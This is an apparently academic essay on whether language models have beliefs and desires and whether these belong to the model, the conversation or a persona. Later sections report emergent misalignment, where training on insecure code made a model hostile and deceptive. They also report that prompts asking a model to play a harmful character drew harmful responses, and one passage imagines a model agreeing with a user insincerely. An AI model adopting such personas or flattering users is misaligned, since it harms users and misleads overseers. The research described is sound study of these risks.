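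Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures probably won't look like the pursuit of any stable goal. That may be true of the failures, but the systems could still have stable goals. A keen chess player who loses every game through a different blunder has high error-incoherence, yet consistently wants to win. Error-incoherence is measured against a target that researchers have chosen, such as the correct answer to a question, so it can't be used to score a preference between two outcomes when neither is correct.

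For example, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Every network had the same target, and the larger ones came closer to it. But as the networks grew, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably. Bias fell faster than variance, so a rising share of the remaining error was random.

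## Whether beliefs and desires predict what a language model does

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires when attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, so measured preferences and steady work on a task matter to them. On this view, experiments can largely settle whether language models have beliefs and desires, once we know how accurate the predictions must be.

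### The intentional stance

Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. DeVita quotes his instructions for it in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*. The observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the system will act on its beliefs to further its goals. Someone who knows that Maria has a noon meeting in Leeds and has read the timetable can predict where she will be at ten past ten without knowing anything about her brain.

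According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett held that anything this strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Davidson held a similar view, in which an interpreter works out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings together from what the stranger says and does, assuming that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough for having beliefs and desires, from supplemented versions that add a further condition.

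In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means if we knew every physical fact about him. Lewis proposed several constraints on the answer. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be roughly the ones we would have had with his evidence and upbringing, a requirement Lewis called charity. Charity helps us interpret a chess player who loses every game. Few people with an ordinary upbringing would want to lose and be very good at it, so we conclude that the player wants to win and is bad at chess. Charity helps less with a language model, because nobody knows what a person would want after an upbringing that consisted of predicting trillions of words.

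Dennett also saw that we can find beliefs and desires to fit almost anything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But we already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match. Dennett therefore required the attribution to give us predictive power we did not have before. He thought that for people and some computers, no other practical method would give us that power. This requirement also rules out the utility function that fits a broken calculator.

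The case for attributing beliefs and desires to a system therefore depends on how well other descriptions explain its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that physics predicts an apple's fall, and we gain nothing by adding that the apple wants to reach the ground. With people, beliefs and desires explain behaviour more easily than the details of the brain do. Lederman and Mahowald think beliefs and desires may also explain a language model's behaviour more easily than the details of its implementation do. They stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and that it does not require consciousness or intelligence.

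The most obvious alternative to describing a language model in terms of beliefs and desires is to say that it produces probable text. This is true, but to predict the output from it, an observer has to know which text is probable. If a coding agent has just read that three tests are failing, the observer would probably ask what a competent programmer who wanted the tests to pass would do next. That prediction still relies on attributing a belief and a desire, if only to an imaginary author. The probable-text description works better when no single agent would write the likely text, as when a model without post-training continues a station announcement with an angry reply from a passenger.

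### The objection from instability

Goldstein and Levinstein worry that language models are too sensitive to wording. This is most serious for interpretationists, who attribute beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. If a comma can change a model's apparent desires, an observer who inferred them from one prompt will make bad predictions about the next. Representationalists can also examine the model's internal states, but Goldstein and Levinstein add that a state may not count as a belief if it doesn't consistently guide behaviour across prompts.

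Some researchers see the best evidence for beliefs and desires in agents that write and test software over many steps. Such an agent breaks its objective into parts, often writes out a plan, and changes it when something fails. But these researchers note that the agent's goals come from the user's prompt and that it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. They also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that post-training gives models shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than an ability to weigh norms against each other. The agent's apparent goals may then be a mix of tendencies from pretraining, post-training, the system prompt and the user.

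The source of a goal should not matter much to an interpretationist. An employee's goals at work also come from other people, and we still use them to predict what the employee will do. The absence of memory limits how long a desire can last, but a user could remove much of that limit by giving the agent its notes from the previous session. Conflicting instructions are a more serious problem. If no rule determines which instruction prevails, even an observer who knows all of them cannot tell what the agent will do.

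Goldstein and Levinstein also cite an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder. GPT-4's offers did not change in this way, but it tended to ask for less as responder if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein treat such adjustments as a sign that models can deal with other agents. One could also treat them as instability, since the rules and the money were the same each time. Playing the responder may have changed GPT-3's belief about which offers people reject, or it may have made the other player's share matter more to it. We could test this by having the model play the responder and then making it a proposer whose offer the other player has to accept.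 It would still offer more only if the other player's share had come to matter more to it.

Goldstein and Levinstein give two replies to the objection. One is that each conversation is a separate agent, which shifts the question to what kind of thing has desires. The other is that the model always wants something like pleasing the user, and we can check the predictions that follow from this.

### What a desire to please would rule out

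We can define the goal of pleasing the user more exactly by comparing it with two similar goals, doing what the user asks and giving cooperative responses. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) observes that people ask and answer questions for reasons, and asks whether language models want to give such responses.

Suppose a user shows a model a bad poem and asks for an honest mark out of ten. A model that wants to please has a reason to give an eight, and a model that wants to do what it is asked should give a three. Suppose instead that a user asks which platform the 10:15 leaves from, and the model has read that the train is cancelled. A cooperative speaker would mention this, although the user did not ask and will not be pleased, whereas a model that wanted only to do what it was asked would just name the platform.

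A desire to please also implies that the model will treat two prompts alike if they give it the same evidence about what the user would like, even if one has an extra comma. If we tell the model that the user's tastes are the opposite of what it had assumed, its answers should reverse too. If the model does not know what the user would like, and asking is easy, it should sometimes ask. A model that does none of these things is not trying to please anyone.

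Some of this evidence already exists. Models refuse harmful requests, even polite ones, and refusing seldom pleases the user. In the tests by Menon and colleagues, GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt every time the user's request conflicted with it. So pleasing the user cannot be the only stable goal of these models.

A defender could say that the model wants to please somebody else, such as the developer or the people who rated its answers in training. We could still test this by collecting ratings of new answers and checking whether the model prefers the ones that raters like. But raters approve of different things in different tasks, such as checkmate in a chess game and rhyme in a poem. To predict the model's behaviour, an observer would need to know what raters approve of in every kind of task, so the single goal would make prediction only slightly easier. It would help more if the same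 few standards, such as accuracy and politeness, explained the ratings in most tasks.

Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a model's outputs may vary because it does not always say what it believes. If so, contradictory answers are evidence of lying rather than of missing beliefs. We can check for lying because a liar's real belief still guides actions that the listener does not see. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model agrees, and the user then asks it to address a letter to the national parliament. If the model addresses the letter to Canberra, it probably agreed out of politeness. If it gives a Sydney address, it may have changed its mind or may still be pretending. To find out which, we would need to look at an action that the user could not connect with the earlier conversation.

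### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

Most philosophers do not accept that being interpretable as having beliefs is enough for having them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets this dispute aside by applying the interpretationist's definition to new terms. A system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as that of a system that believes *p*, and a *quasi-desire* is defined in the same way. An interpretationist would say that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are beliefs and desires, but Chalmers leaves this open.

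Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires can still explain behaviour. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution is the most helpful one, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as possible, then other things being equal it will give that solution. Chalmers accepts that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat and a quasi-desire to cover the floor. Of the three things that "the belief-desire model applies" can mean, quasi-beliefs concern the claim about prediction and don't settle the claim about inner roles.

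Chalmers answers the worry about instability by saying that interpretation does not require consistency everywhere. A model may have quasi-beliefs on subjects where its answers are consistent and lack them elsewhere. He thinks current models are consistent enough to have many. Similarly, a person can have firm beliefs about trains and none about monetary policy, even if they will answer questions about both. Since Ward and colleagues found that the same trait can be stable in one context and not in another, whether a model has quasi-beliefs may depend on the context as well as the subject.

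This answer works better for belief than for desire. Millions of documents give the same capital for France, and most prompts don't change what a model treats as the capital. But people use prompts largely to set a model's goals, so we should expect its quasi-desires to be the least consistent from one context to another.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that the approach is of limited use. If someone tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly". Congdon thinks a state that one prompt can reverse is a prediction about the present context, not a psychological state, and that it may be better to say that models predict and steer than that they believe and desire. He does allow for a few lasting preferences across a whole model, such as the concern for animal welfare in Anthropic's Claude models. He also objects that the definition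 is too broad, since even ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, could count as having a quasi-desire to learn more about the person typing.

The villain is a good test case because the role doesn't invert everything. A villain who means to poison a rival in Leeds has to know which substances are poisonous and which trains go to Leeds. A model that plays the part convincingly will therefore keep most of its quasi-beliefs about chemistry and railways, but change what it approves of and what it is willing to say. Anyone who has read the prompt can easily predict this change. Congdon is right that an observer who had never seen the prompt would make bad predictions about the villain's aims, but that observer could still predict the villain's route to Leeds.

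DeVita objects instead that words such as "believe" and "want" carry the psychology of living things, so people who use them of a language model will be inclined to attribute the rest of that psychology to it. The prefix "quasi-" blocks this inference, but DeVita thinks it leaves only hollow explanations, which could miss whatever complex states a model really has. DeVita proposes neutral terms. In a *B-state*, a system answers a query from its store of information and attaches a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. In a *D-state*, it ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal and produces the highest-ranked one.

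These terms may prevent some confusion, but they don't avoid the problem of context. A ranking relative to a goal is very close to a utility function, and an observer still has to find out whether the ranking that explains one answer helps predict the next. If the ranking changes with every query, attributing D-states to a model is no more useful for prediction than attributing quasi-desires to it.

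### One number for each belief

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder published the most direct test of whether attributing beliefs and desires to a language model helps predict what it does. They looked for a single degree of belief behind a model's answers to many questions.

The experiments covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf from the viewpoint of a player on the villagers' side and had to judge whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about two versions of a social-science survey and had to judge which would produce the higher average response. Each domain had 500 cases, with 16 prompts per case.

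Three of the prompts asked how likely the unknown fact was, as a number, as a choice between ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked what to do, for example whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 put the decision in three different ways:

- Four stated a threshold, such as screening the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
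- Four offered a bet, such as gaining 4 points if the patient has the disease and losing 1 point if not.
- Four stated costs, such as a missed case being 4 times as bad as an unnecessary screening.

These three examples are the same decision for an agent that cares only about the average result. At a probability of 20%, the bet gains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points on average and loses 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it breaks even. In general, a bet that gains *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for *r*, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

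They wrote *z* for the model's degree of belief in a given case and assumed that each decision depends on it as follows:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

Here aⱼ = 1 means the model takes the action in prompt *j*, for instance by recommending screening. The *logit* of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so a probability of 20%, with odds of 1 to 4, has a logit of about −1.39. The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case in a domain, while *z* varies. If αⱼ is 2.77 and βⱼ is 2, multiplying the odds of disease by 4 and squaring the result gives the odds that the model recommends screening. A model that gives the disease a probability of 20% will therefore recommend screening half the time. At a probability of 33% it will do so 80% of the time, and at 11% only 20% of the time. A larger βⱼ would make the change more sudden, and a very large one would make the model act on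 a sharp threshold.

The formula has to be this simple for the test to be meaningful. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number could encode any behaviour if the rule connecting the two were complicated enough. They required βⱼ to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely, and fixed the scale of *z* by making it the average of the model's reported probabilities.

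They fitted the formula on one set of cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, inferring *z* from the decisions to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ordering would score 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower.

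The predictions also carried over to new kinds of prompt. Smolin and Wilder fitted a version of the formula that included the threshold implied by each prompt, using two of the three domains and two of the three ways of presenting the decision. For the most capable models, it still predicted decisions accurately when the remaining domain was combined with the remaining presentation. This is the sort of success Dennett asked for, since an observer who had only memorised how a model responds to bets on kidney disease could not predict how it responds to thresholds in Werewolf.

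Two more flexible descriptions predicted the models' decisions no better. One allowed the curve connecting belief to action to bend. The other allowed a second number for each case, which made no detectable difference. If a model's decision to screen patients had depended on how sympathetic they seemed as well as how likely they were to be ill, a second number should have improved the predictions.

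One might object that the test is too easy, because a kidney-risk calculator that printed one probability and compared it with a threshold would pass perfectly on the medical cases. An interpretationist could reply that the calculator has one very simple belief, while the language models passed in three unrelated domains after reading ordinary prose. Still, the objection shows that the result counts for little with anyone who thinks that successful prediction is not enough to establish belief. Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

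They also tested for framing effects by calculating the degree of belief at which each model was equally likely to act or not. In the example above, this figure should be 20% for a model that follows its instructions, whether the prompt gives a 20% threshold, a bet at 4 to 1 or a cost ratio of 4. In weaker models the figure varied with the framing and was often higher for bets. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. Shanahan's worry about small changes of wording therefore seems to apply less to recent models, at least for decisions of this kind.

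### Where the aims came from

The experiment was about belief, and its prompts supplied most of the aims that desires would otherwise provide. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt gave a threshold, a payoff or a cost. An observer who predicts that a model will accept a bet at 4 to 1 combines a belief inferred from the model's other answers with an aim taken from the prompt. The successful predictions support the view that capable models combine fairly stable beliefs with whatever aims a prompt gives them, but they do not show that the models have desires of their own.

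Even the prompts that only asked for a decision gave the model a goal. The survey prompt stated that the goal was to find treatments with the largest positive effect, and the Werewolf prompt described a final vote from the villagers' side. Only the medical prompt left the model to decide how bad a missed illness is compared with an unnecessary test.

We could build an experiment on desire from that prompt. If a model recommends screening whenever it thinks the probability of disease is above 10%, it is treating a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary screening. We could measure this ratio when the model is advising a doctor, and again when the same patients appear in a newspaper column and a vlog script. If the reported probabilities and the ratio both stayed the same, the model would have a stable preference that nobody had stated in the prompt. If only the ratio changed, we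 would have evidence that the context had changed what the model wanted and not what it believed. Smolin and Wilder used only one such prompt, so we cannot tell from their results which would happen.

Their results still bear on premise 1, which requires desires that an observer can carry from one situation to another. The observer carried only the beliefs from one prompt to the next, took the aim from each new prompt, and still predicted well. For decisions like these, prediction needs beliefs that last longer than a prompt, but not desires that do. It also needs the model to adopt the stated aim reliably. The model might do this because it has a lasting desire to do what it is asked, which would contradict premise 3, or it might adopt each aim for a moment and then drop it. We cannot tell which, because the prompts never set the request against anything else the model might want.

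The test also covered only single decisions about yes-or-no facts. Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work, and add that a model's beliefs can shift as it reasons, so two runs on the same case may differ.

### Inconsistent probabilities

Decision theory requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability, not just to rise and fall with a model's decisions. Several researchers have found that language models' degrees of belief do not obey these laws. Smolin and Wilder cite Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths's *Incoherent probability judgments in large language models* (2024) and Chacha Chen and colleagues' *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026).

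A Bayesian agent revises its probabilities by a fixed rule when it gets new evidence. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the 10:15 train is not running, and that a warning on the departures board is four times as likely when it is not running as when it is. The warning changes the odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 4, so the assistant should now think there is a 50% chance. If it reports 80%, its new belief does not follow from its earlier ones, and an observer who used those earlier beliefs and the rule to predict its answer would be wrong.

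Concordance can be high even when a model's probabilities are incoherent. A model might add ten percentage points to the probability of whatever it is asked about. It would then give a patient a 50% chance of having kidney disease when it should say 40%, and a 70% chance of not having it when it should say 60%. The two answers add up to 120%, when they should add up to 100%. But adding ten points for every patient leaves the patients in the same order, so an observer could still predict which of them the model would be more inclined to screen. The formula that Smolin and Wilder used can also compensate for much of a constant error like this, because it fits the value of α to the model's behaviour.

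So Chen and colleagues' claim that the probabilities are inconsistent is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's claim that belief is a useful description. The second finding is about how a model's answers to different questions about one case relate to each other, not whether the model revises its beliefs correctly when new evidence arrives. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but do not hold them directly as probabilities. They also note that people contradict themselves in the same ways, and we do not usually conclude that people have no beliefs.

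A model's stated beliefs may also fail to match its actions. Suppose a model says that an event is 60% likely and then turns down a bet that would win 2 points if it happens and lose 1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. The model may have no settled belief, or it may dislike risk. If it dislikes risk, the refusal reflects a desire, and the model should turn down other risky bets too.

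### Sceptics about intention

Some philosophers think predictive success is irrelevant. Shanahan (2022) argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make people see language models as more human than they are, and that we should keep reminding ourselves how the systems work. When we give a model the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it returns "Neil Armstrong", we have in effect asked which words are likely to come next in text like its training data.

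An interpretationist can accept this account of the mechanism. People can also be described in terms of neurons, and that description is compatible with saying that they want lunch. But Shanahan's example shows that a single answer is weak evidence of a belief. A belief about the Moon landing and a habit of completing that sentence predict the same two words. Their predictions differ when the model has to use the fact to answer another question, such as whether the first person on the Moon could have met Queen Victoria.

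In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025), Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue for the stronger conclusion that what a language model writes has no literal meaning, however useful it may be to the reader. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Mallory takes the milder view that chatbots lack the intention to communicate, but that we can treat their words as meaningful within a kind of make-believe.

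Lederman and Mahowald reason in the opposite direction, from meaning to intention. They discuss cases in which a language model makes up a name and uses it for a new thing. Text copied from people could inherit its meaning from them, but nobody had used this name before. One explanation, which interpretationists can accept, is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the name means anything. Because both sides connect meaning with intention, the apparent meaning of a model's words cannot settle whether it has intentions without begging the question against one side.

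Whether a model's words have meaning is a separate question from whether it has desires. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. We may doubt that this person means anything by the sentences, but not that they have beliefs and desires. Likewise, a coding agent could want the tests to pass without intending to communicate anything. To rule out such a desire, a sceptic would have to show that the agent does not intend to repair the program. An interpretationist will reply that having this intention consists in persisting after each failed test, as the agent does.

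Other sceptics say that language models only play the part of agents. Dung and Thormann (2026) discuss a model that describes its own stage fright. The model may be producing what a nervous performer would say without being in any state like nervousness. They ask what evidence would distinguish such role-play from genuine agency. Prediction alone seems unlikely to do so, because someone who attributes a fear of audiences to the model and someone who thinks it is playing a nervous character will both expect it to make excuses when the user invites it to give a speech.

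## Whether the desires belong to the model, the conversation or the persona

Someone who attributes stage fright to a language model also has to say whether it belongs to the model, to the one conversation in which the model described its nerves, or just to the nervous character that appeared there. The model may be explaining tax law in a thousand other conversations at the same moment. Premise 4 of the argument against applying the belief-desire model is that nothing smaller than the whole language model has fixed desires. If that is false, the chess player, the poet and the haggler could be three agents, each with one fixed desire.

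Beckmann and Butlin use the term *individuation problem* for the question of which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. Even someone who treats a model's beliefs and desires as a useful fiction has to answer it, because fictional beliefs and desires must still be attributed to something.

### The model and its hardware

The most obvious candidate for having the desires is the model itself, meaning its weights and design. It outlasts every conversation, and any desire that post-training produced must depend on its weights. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects this answer for three reasons. A model is an abstract object, like a recipe, and need not ever be run. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to can learn our name. It behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires describes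 it. Counting only models that somebody is running avoids the first problem but not the third. A model's stable desires would probably be few and general, such as the concern for animal welfare that Congdon attributes to Claude models.

A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware that runs the model for some period. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, so knowing which hardware computed the last chess move doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Each processor also handles many conversations at once, and a chip that computes a chess move may be computing a line of poetry for somebody else. A physical instance would therefore have desires as mixed as the model's, and would lose its interest in the game whenever the next message was processed elsewhere.

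### What one token passes on to the next

A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, so the same instance can play a whole chess game even if the computation moves from one building to another. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an online post, compares such an entity to the shopping cart on a retailer's website. We don't conclude that the cart isn't real just because it runs on machines around the world.

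In *AI consciousness: A centrist manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because each step of a conversation is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and only the written record connects the steps. Birch allows that computing a single token might involve momentary mental states, but a state that brief could not guide a coding agent through three failed tests.

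Beckmann and Butlin reply that the written record is not all that one step passes on to the next. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. Information moves between tokens through a process called *attention*:

1. In each layer, the model computes a *key* for the token, which indicates what kind of information it carries, and a *value*, which contains the information. It stores both.
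2. At a later token, the model computes a *query* and compares it with the stored keys.
3. It adds the stored values to the later token's list of numbers, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better.

The model does this many times in parallel. In each of its 80 layers, Llama 3 70B has eight links from the 101st token to each of the 100 earlier tokens. That makes 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers.

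"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how Claude rhymed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An internal signal for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and attention carried the signal forward while Claude wrote the words in between. Since the word "rabbit" was not yet in the text, something besides the text was guiding the choice of words.

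Birch could reply that the model can recompute the signal from the text. Companies rely on this when they move a conversation to another server. The new server usually runs the same model over the whole text to rebuild the keys and values, which costs the company less than sending them. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this interrupts the instance, or perhaps replaces it with a near-identical one. But the rebuilt states are so similar that the plan to end on "rabbit" remains, and an observer can predict the second line just as well.

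A virtual instance's desires can last as long as its conversation. In Menon and colleagues' stock-market experiment, most agents kept the same goal through 30 steps of pressure. It is less plausible that the desires belong to the virtual instance if its character changes halfway through the conversation.

### One case and several lines of reasoning

Smolin and Wilder tested whether it is more useful to attribute beliefs to a model or to its separate instances. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason several times about each case, such as whether a Werewolf player was the werewolf, without asking for a probability. They then asked for a probability several times after each line of reasoning. Each model gave 750 answers in each domain, 25 for each of 30 cases.

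About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning came before them. For example, if one line leads to answers of 20% and 40% and another leads to answers of 40% and 60%, the lines average 30% and 50%. Each of these averages is ten points from the overall average of 40%, and each answer is ten points from the average for its line. The variance between the lines and the variance within them are both 10² = 100, so the line of reasoning accounts for half of the total variance.

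Evidence from one line of reasoning helped to predict answers given after a different one, though evidence from the same line generally helped more. So instances seem to share some beliefs because they have the same weights, and to form others as they reason.

We could test a desire the same way by having a model reason several times about how bad a missed illness is compared with an unnecessary medical test, then make several decisions about patients after each round of reasoning. If the relative weight it gave the two errors was similar across decisions that followed the same reasoning but differed between rounds, this preference would also belong partly to the instance.

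### Conversations that pass between models

Some chat services send one message to a fast model and the next to a slower one that reasons for longer. The user would then be talking to two virtual instances. Chalmers prefers to say that the user is talking to one *thread*, a chain of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. According to Congdon, Chalmers regards this transfer as a kind of memory and favours theories on which psychological links such as memory, rather than a continuing body, make someone the same person over time.

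Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model cannot use the old model's keys and values, which work only with the weights that computed them. It has to compute its own from the text. If the switch came after the words "His hunger", the new model might continue with "grew into a lifelong habit". The plan to end on "rabbit" would be gone, even though it was still as good a plan as before. They therefore think such a conversation involves one mind after another.

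Congdon suggests, more radically, that threads exist at the level of the single token, if they exist at all. He expects that two models could take turns writing single tokens and still produce a coherent response, although he has not tried it. But a coherent response is weak evidence of a lasting aim, because two models could write a sensible line together even if one was aiming for "rabbit" and the other for "habit".

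In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) answer Birch differently. They argue that the lasting partner is a *character* that emerges from the exchange between the user and one or more models, so it doesn't have to be inside any of them. They borrow Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*, one that lets us describe something more briefly than by listing every detail. On this view, a character has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the most efficient way to predict the conversation.

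They compare this to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her love of courtly order, but he can predict it just as well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about the queen. Roberta's beliefs and desires also explain why she sometimes steps out of character to discuss the rules, so we don't need to attribute a separate mind to the queen.

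Keeling and Street think that language models differ because nothing corresponds to Roberta. Several models may produce a single character, and outside dialogues a chatbot's underlying model often behaves like a text predictor. They also contrast a chatbot with Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wanted, because the ball never does anything to prove either of them wrong. But two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and see.

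This is a good reply to the claim that users merely imagine the character, but a less convincing reason to prefer characters to virtual instances when a single model runs the whole conversation. In that case, we might predict the output equally well by attributing the desires to the instance. Keeling and Street also accept that some characters have so little detail that we don't need to attribute minds to them. If a user types "You are a pirate", for example, we can predict that the model will write "arrr" without attributing a desire for treasure to the pirate.

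### Evidence that personas have a mechanism

A persona would be a better candidate for having desires than a passing role if something in the model kept the persona's goals together. Researchers have found evidence of this in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One method is to instruct a model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. The result is a *persona vector*, a direction in the space of possible activations. Beckmann and Butlin report that Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found such vectors for evil, flattery and making things up. Adding a vector to the activations makes the model show more of the trait, and subtracting it makes the model show less.

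Persona vectors help explain a result known as *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then expressed hostility to humans and gave violent or deceptive advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not. The flawed code could hardly have taught GPT-4o what to say about such different subjects. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the model could already produce these answers, and that the training moved its activations along a persona vector that made them more likely. In another study, training on bad medical advice and training on dangerous advice about extreme sports moved models' activations in nearly the same direction.

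In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that training shifts a model toward the sort of character who would give the responses in the training examples. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the model's character more malicious in general. Their theory also fits the results when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. The code is nearly the same, but writing it is now evidence of following instructions, and the trained model does not become broadly malicious.

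Many apparent goals change together, which is what matters for premise 4. If a model acquired a separate goal for each type of prompt, what it learned about databases should not make it hostile in a conversation about dinner. Some evidence also suggests that preferences belong to personas more than to the model. Oscar Gilg and colleagues (2026) found an internal signal that was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email when the model was its usual self. When the model took on an evil persona, the signal became strong for phishing.

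### How firmly a model stays in character

According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to produce many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They leave open whether the Assistant is the only agent. The model might instead be like an actor who has purposes of its own and plays the Assistant only when doing so serves those purposes.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant persona inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each prompt. They averaged the activations for each role and found the directions in which these averages varied most. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation. The direction that accounted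 for the most variation had roles such as consultant and reviewer at one end and roles such as ghost and bard at the other. The models' default behaviour was close to the consultant end.

They then defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for the roles a model fully adopted. To test whether this direction affects behaviour, they used 1,100 prompts that asked a model to play a harmful character and then made a harmful request. The models responded harmfully 65% to 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the requests alone. Shifting the activations towards the Assistant made harmful responses much less common.

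A gentler method, *activation capping*, intervenes only when a model has moved too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Capping sets a minimum for a model's position along the Assistant Axis, a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If the minimum is 5, capping moves a model at position 3 to 5 and leaves a model at position 6 unchanged. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama in this way reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without making the models worse at instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence.

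Models can also leave the Assistant persona without anyone asking them to. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. But a model's position on the axis does not show what it wants after it has drifted. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, yet models that had played the demon gave more harmful answers.

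Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a persona is "sticky", meaning that a model tends to stay in it. They tested this on a conversation in which Qwen had come to describe itself as conscious. They changed only the stored keys and values for the tokens Qwen had written, moving them about 15% along the axis towards the Assistant. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a language model every time. Without the change, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. A model therefore seems to keep a persona partly by attending to what it computed while in that persona.

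But Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. They concluded that a model's position depends more on that message than on its previous position. The two results may be compatible, because a user who has spent an hour discussing machine consciousness will probably send another message about it. We could test this by asking for a packing list at that point. If Qwen immediately became the ordinary Assistant again, its other persona had little tendency to persist on its own.

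### Personas as bearers

Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways a persona could be the bearer of desires. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active. Its desires should be more consistent than those of the whole instance, because when the persona changes, so does the bearer. But the persona may not be active all the time. In another small experiment, Qwen's position on the Assistant Axis while it read the user's messages hardly depended on which persona it used in its replies. If the persona is not always active, either it exists only intermittently or it continues to exist because the model is ready to return to it.

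On the *model-persona view*, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a running model that produce a persona's behaviour, across all the conversations where they are active. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user who becomes attached to a persona called Aura, loses the account, then starts again with the same model and brings Aura back. It seems natural to say that the user has found Aura again, even though the new Aura remembers nothing.

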